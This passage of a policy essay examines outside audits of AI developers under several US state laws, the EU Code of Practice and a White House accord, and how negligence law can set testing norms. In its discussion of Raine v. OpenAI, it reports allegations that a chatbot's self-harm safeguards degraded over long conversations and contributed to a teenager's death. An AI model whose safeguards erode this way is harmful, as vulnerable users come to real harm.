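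Watchdogs probably don't need to register. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A watchdog that uses dummy accounts to test a chatbot's replies wouldn't normally be doing that.

New York's RAISE Act originally required audits as well, but the NYU centre reports that this requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. The table shows the current state of outside checks.

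| Law or code | Does a developer need an outside check? | Who decides that the outsider is qualified? | What does the outsider check against? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, with two exceptions | The developer, using the Code's criteria | The Code's rules for evaluations |
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer, using the Act's criteria | One section of the Act and the developer's own framework |
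| California SB 813 | No | The Government Operations Agency | Methods that the verifier proposed and the agency considered |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody | Nothing specified |

These arrangements could complement one another, because Illinois requires an audit but doesn't specify who is competent to do it. California plans to identify competent auditors, although it doesn't require developers to be audited. A developer could meet its duty in Illinois by hiring a verifier that California had designated. But Illinois doesn't require this, so a developer that expected an unfavorable report could choose someone else.

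### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its terms resemble the Illinois law, and it could lead to audits more than a year earlier than the law would. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

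A company that signed the accord and never hired an auditor would therefore face embarrassment but no fine. However, SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, so a company that falsely claimed to have passed an outside audit might break California law. A company that wrote the accord's promises into its framework would also have to keep them.

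The accord can't easily replace the state laws because it is voluntary. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if that document requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A new federal statute would be a bigger threat to the state laws, since SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

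By early December 2026, no SB 53 penalty for poor testing appeared to be public. The Illinois audits hadn't begun, and California's agency still had more than a year to write its rules for verifiers.

### What a court can require

Negligence law can make a testing norm binding even if no statute mentions it. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and harmed them as a result. What other companies do is evidence of what care is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive.

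The best-known American case on this point is *The T.J. Hooper*, from 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage without them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device and courts "must in the end say what is required".

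A developer might test its chatbot for suicide risks only with single prompts, as its three main rivals do. If a teenager then came to harm after weeks of conversation in which the chatbot's safeguards gradually failed, the developer could cite its rivals' testing as evidence that its own was reasonable. The teenager's family could answer that researchers had already published tests showing that chatbots do worse in long conversations. That answer would be much stronger for a chatbot released in late 2026 than for one released in 2023, because a court asks what the developer knew or should have known at the time.

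Hand later expressed the underlying comparison as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the danger, P is the amount by which it would do so.

Suppose a chatbot has 5 million teenage users, and testing long conversations and fixing the faults would cost $1 million a year. If this prevented one serious injury for every million users, and a court valued each injury at $2 million, the expected saving would be 5 × $2 million = $10 million, so skipping the test would look careless whatever competitors do. If it prevented only one injury for every 100 million users, the expected saving would be $100,000, and skipping it would look reasonable. These figures are invented. In practice, the probability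 of injury is very hard to estimate, and juries rarely do the calculation with numbers.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a test that doctors had not given. The eye doctors had followed their profession's custom of not routinely checking patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affects about one in 25,000 people of that age. The court held them liable because the test was cheap and harmless. The decision is unusual, since courts normally defer heavily to custom when they judge doctors. AI developers probably would not get the same deference, because they have no comparable professional body or training.

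Test design is already at issue in at least one lawsuit about a chatbot. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company evaluated GPT-4o with single prompts, on which the model scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. According to the complaint, the score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI later tested the model in multi-turn conversations. The parents also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death.

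The drop from 100% to 73.5% may partly reflect harder prompts in the later test. Even if it doesn't, the parents would have to persuade a jury that the test was poor, that a better one would have revealed the fault before release, that OpenAI would then have fixed it, and that the fix would probably have saved their son. The last three points are often the hardest part of a case about a precaution that nobody took.

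Negligence law can also discourage testing. When a company finds that its chatbot fails half of its test prompts about suicide and releases it anyway, its records become evidence that it knew of the danger. Meta's internal red-teaming results have already reached a court in New Mexico this way. A company could respond by testing less, or by involving lawyers so it can try to withhold the results. The *T.J. Hooper* rule works against this, because a company that should have tested can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know.

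Complying with the new statutes won't necessarily protect a developer from such lawsuits. The California and Illinois laws both preserve duties and remedies under other law. Under SB 813, the fact that a developer has had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Courts treat custom in much the same way. A good audit helps the developer, but the injured person can still argue that a careful company would have done more.

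The Illinois and New York laws expressly bar people from suing directly over a breach. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law has no comparable clause, which may give plaintiffs there more room to argue that a company's failure to follow its framework is itself evidence of negligence.

### Do companies write the rules that bind them?

One objection to using industry practice in law is that it is circular. Companies decide what to test, legislators call those tests best practice, and auditors check that the companies ran the tests they chose. A weak practice could become a legal standard without anyone outside the industry judging whether it was good enough.

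Part of this is well supported. SB 53 made developers' own frameworks a legal requirement but left most of the content to them. Companies and their allies also seem to have influenced who checks that content. The Assembly committee recorded that SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030, and that its author dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns. New York's audit requirement was dropped too. But the industry doesn't always win, and its members don't all want the same thing. Illinois passed its law despite what the NYU centre calls a fierce tech lobby, which Anthropic and OpenAI didn't join.

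Defenders of the approach reply that regulators don't know enough to write the methods themselves. In Illinois, the state's emergency management agency administers the law, and it would struggle to design a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus. A method written into law could also be out of date before the law took effect.

This reply holds for test methods, but many of the important rules aren't about methods. A legislature doesn't need to understand virology to require that outsiders get 20 business days for testing, that a company publish its failure rates, or that someone else choose the company's auditor. The EU Code already sets a testing time. Governments can also hire experts. The UK's institute runs advanced evaluations itself, and the European Commission had independent specialists draft its Code.

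Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes letting federal agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them. Even this advocacy group, which wants stricter rules than California's, suggests that the standards could draw on best practices that emerge from the industry's own commitments. Starting there is sensible because people have already tried those practices. This approach becomes circular only if nobody outside the industry can reject a practice that is too weak.

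The laws differ on who can judge whether an evaluation is good enough, and when. An auditor in Illinois can report that a company broke its own framework, but has no duty to judge whether the framework was adequate. California's agency can reject a verifier with poor methods, though developers don't have to hire one. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can conclude that a developer's evaluations don't satisfy the Act even if the developer signed the Code. A court can find that a whole industry tests too little, but only after someone is hurt and sues.
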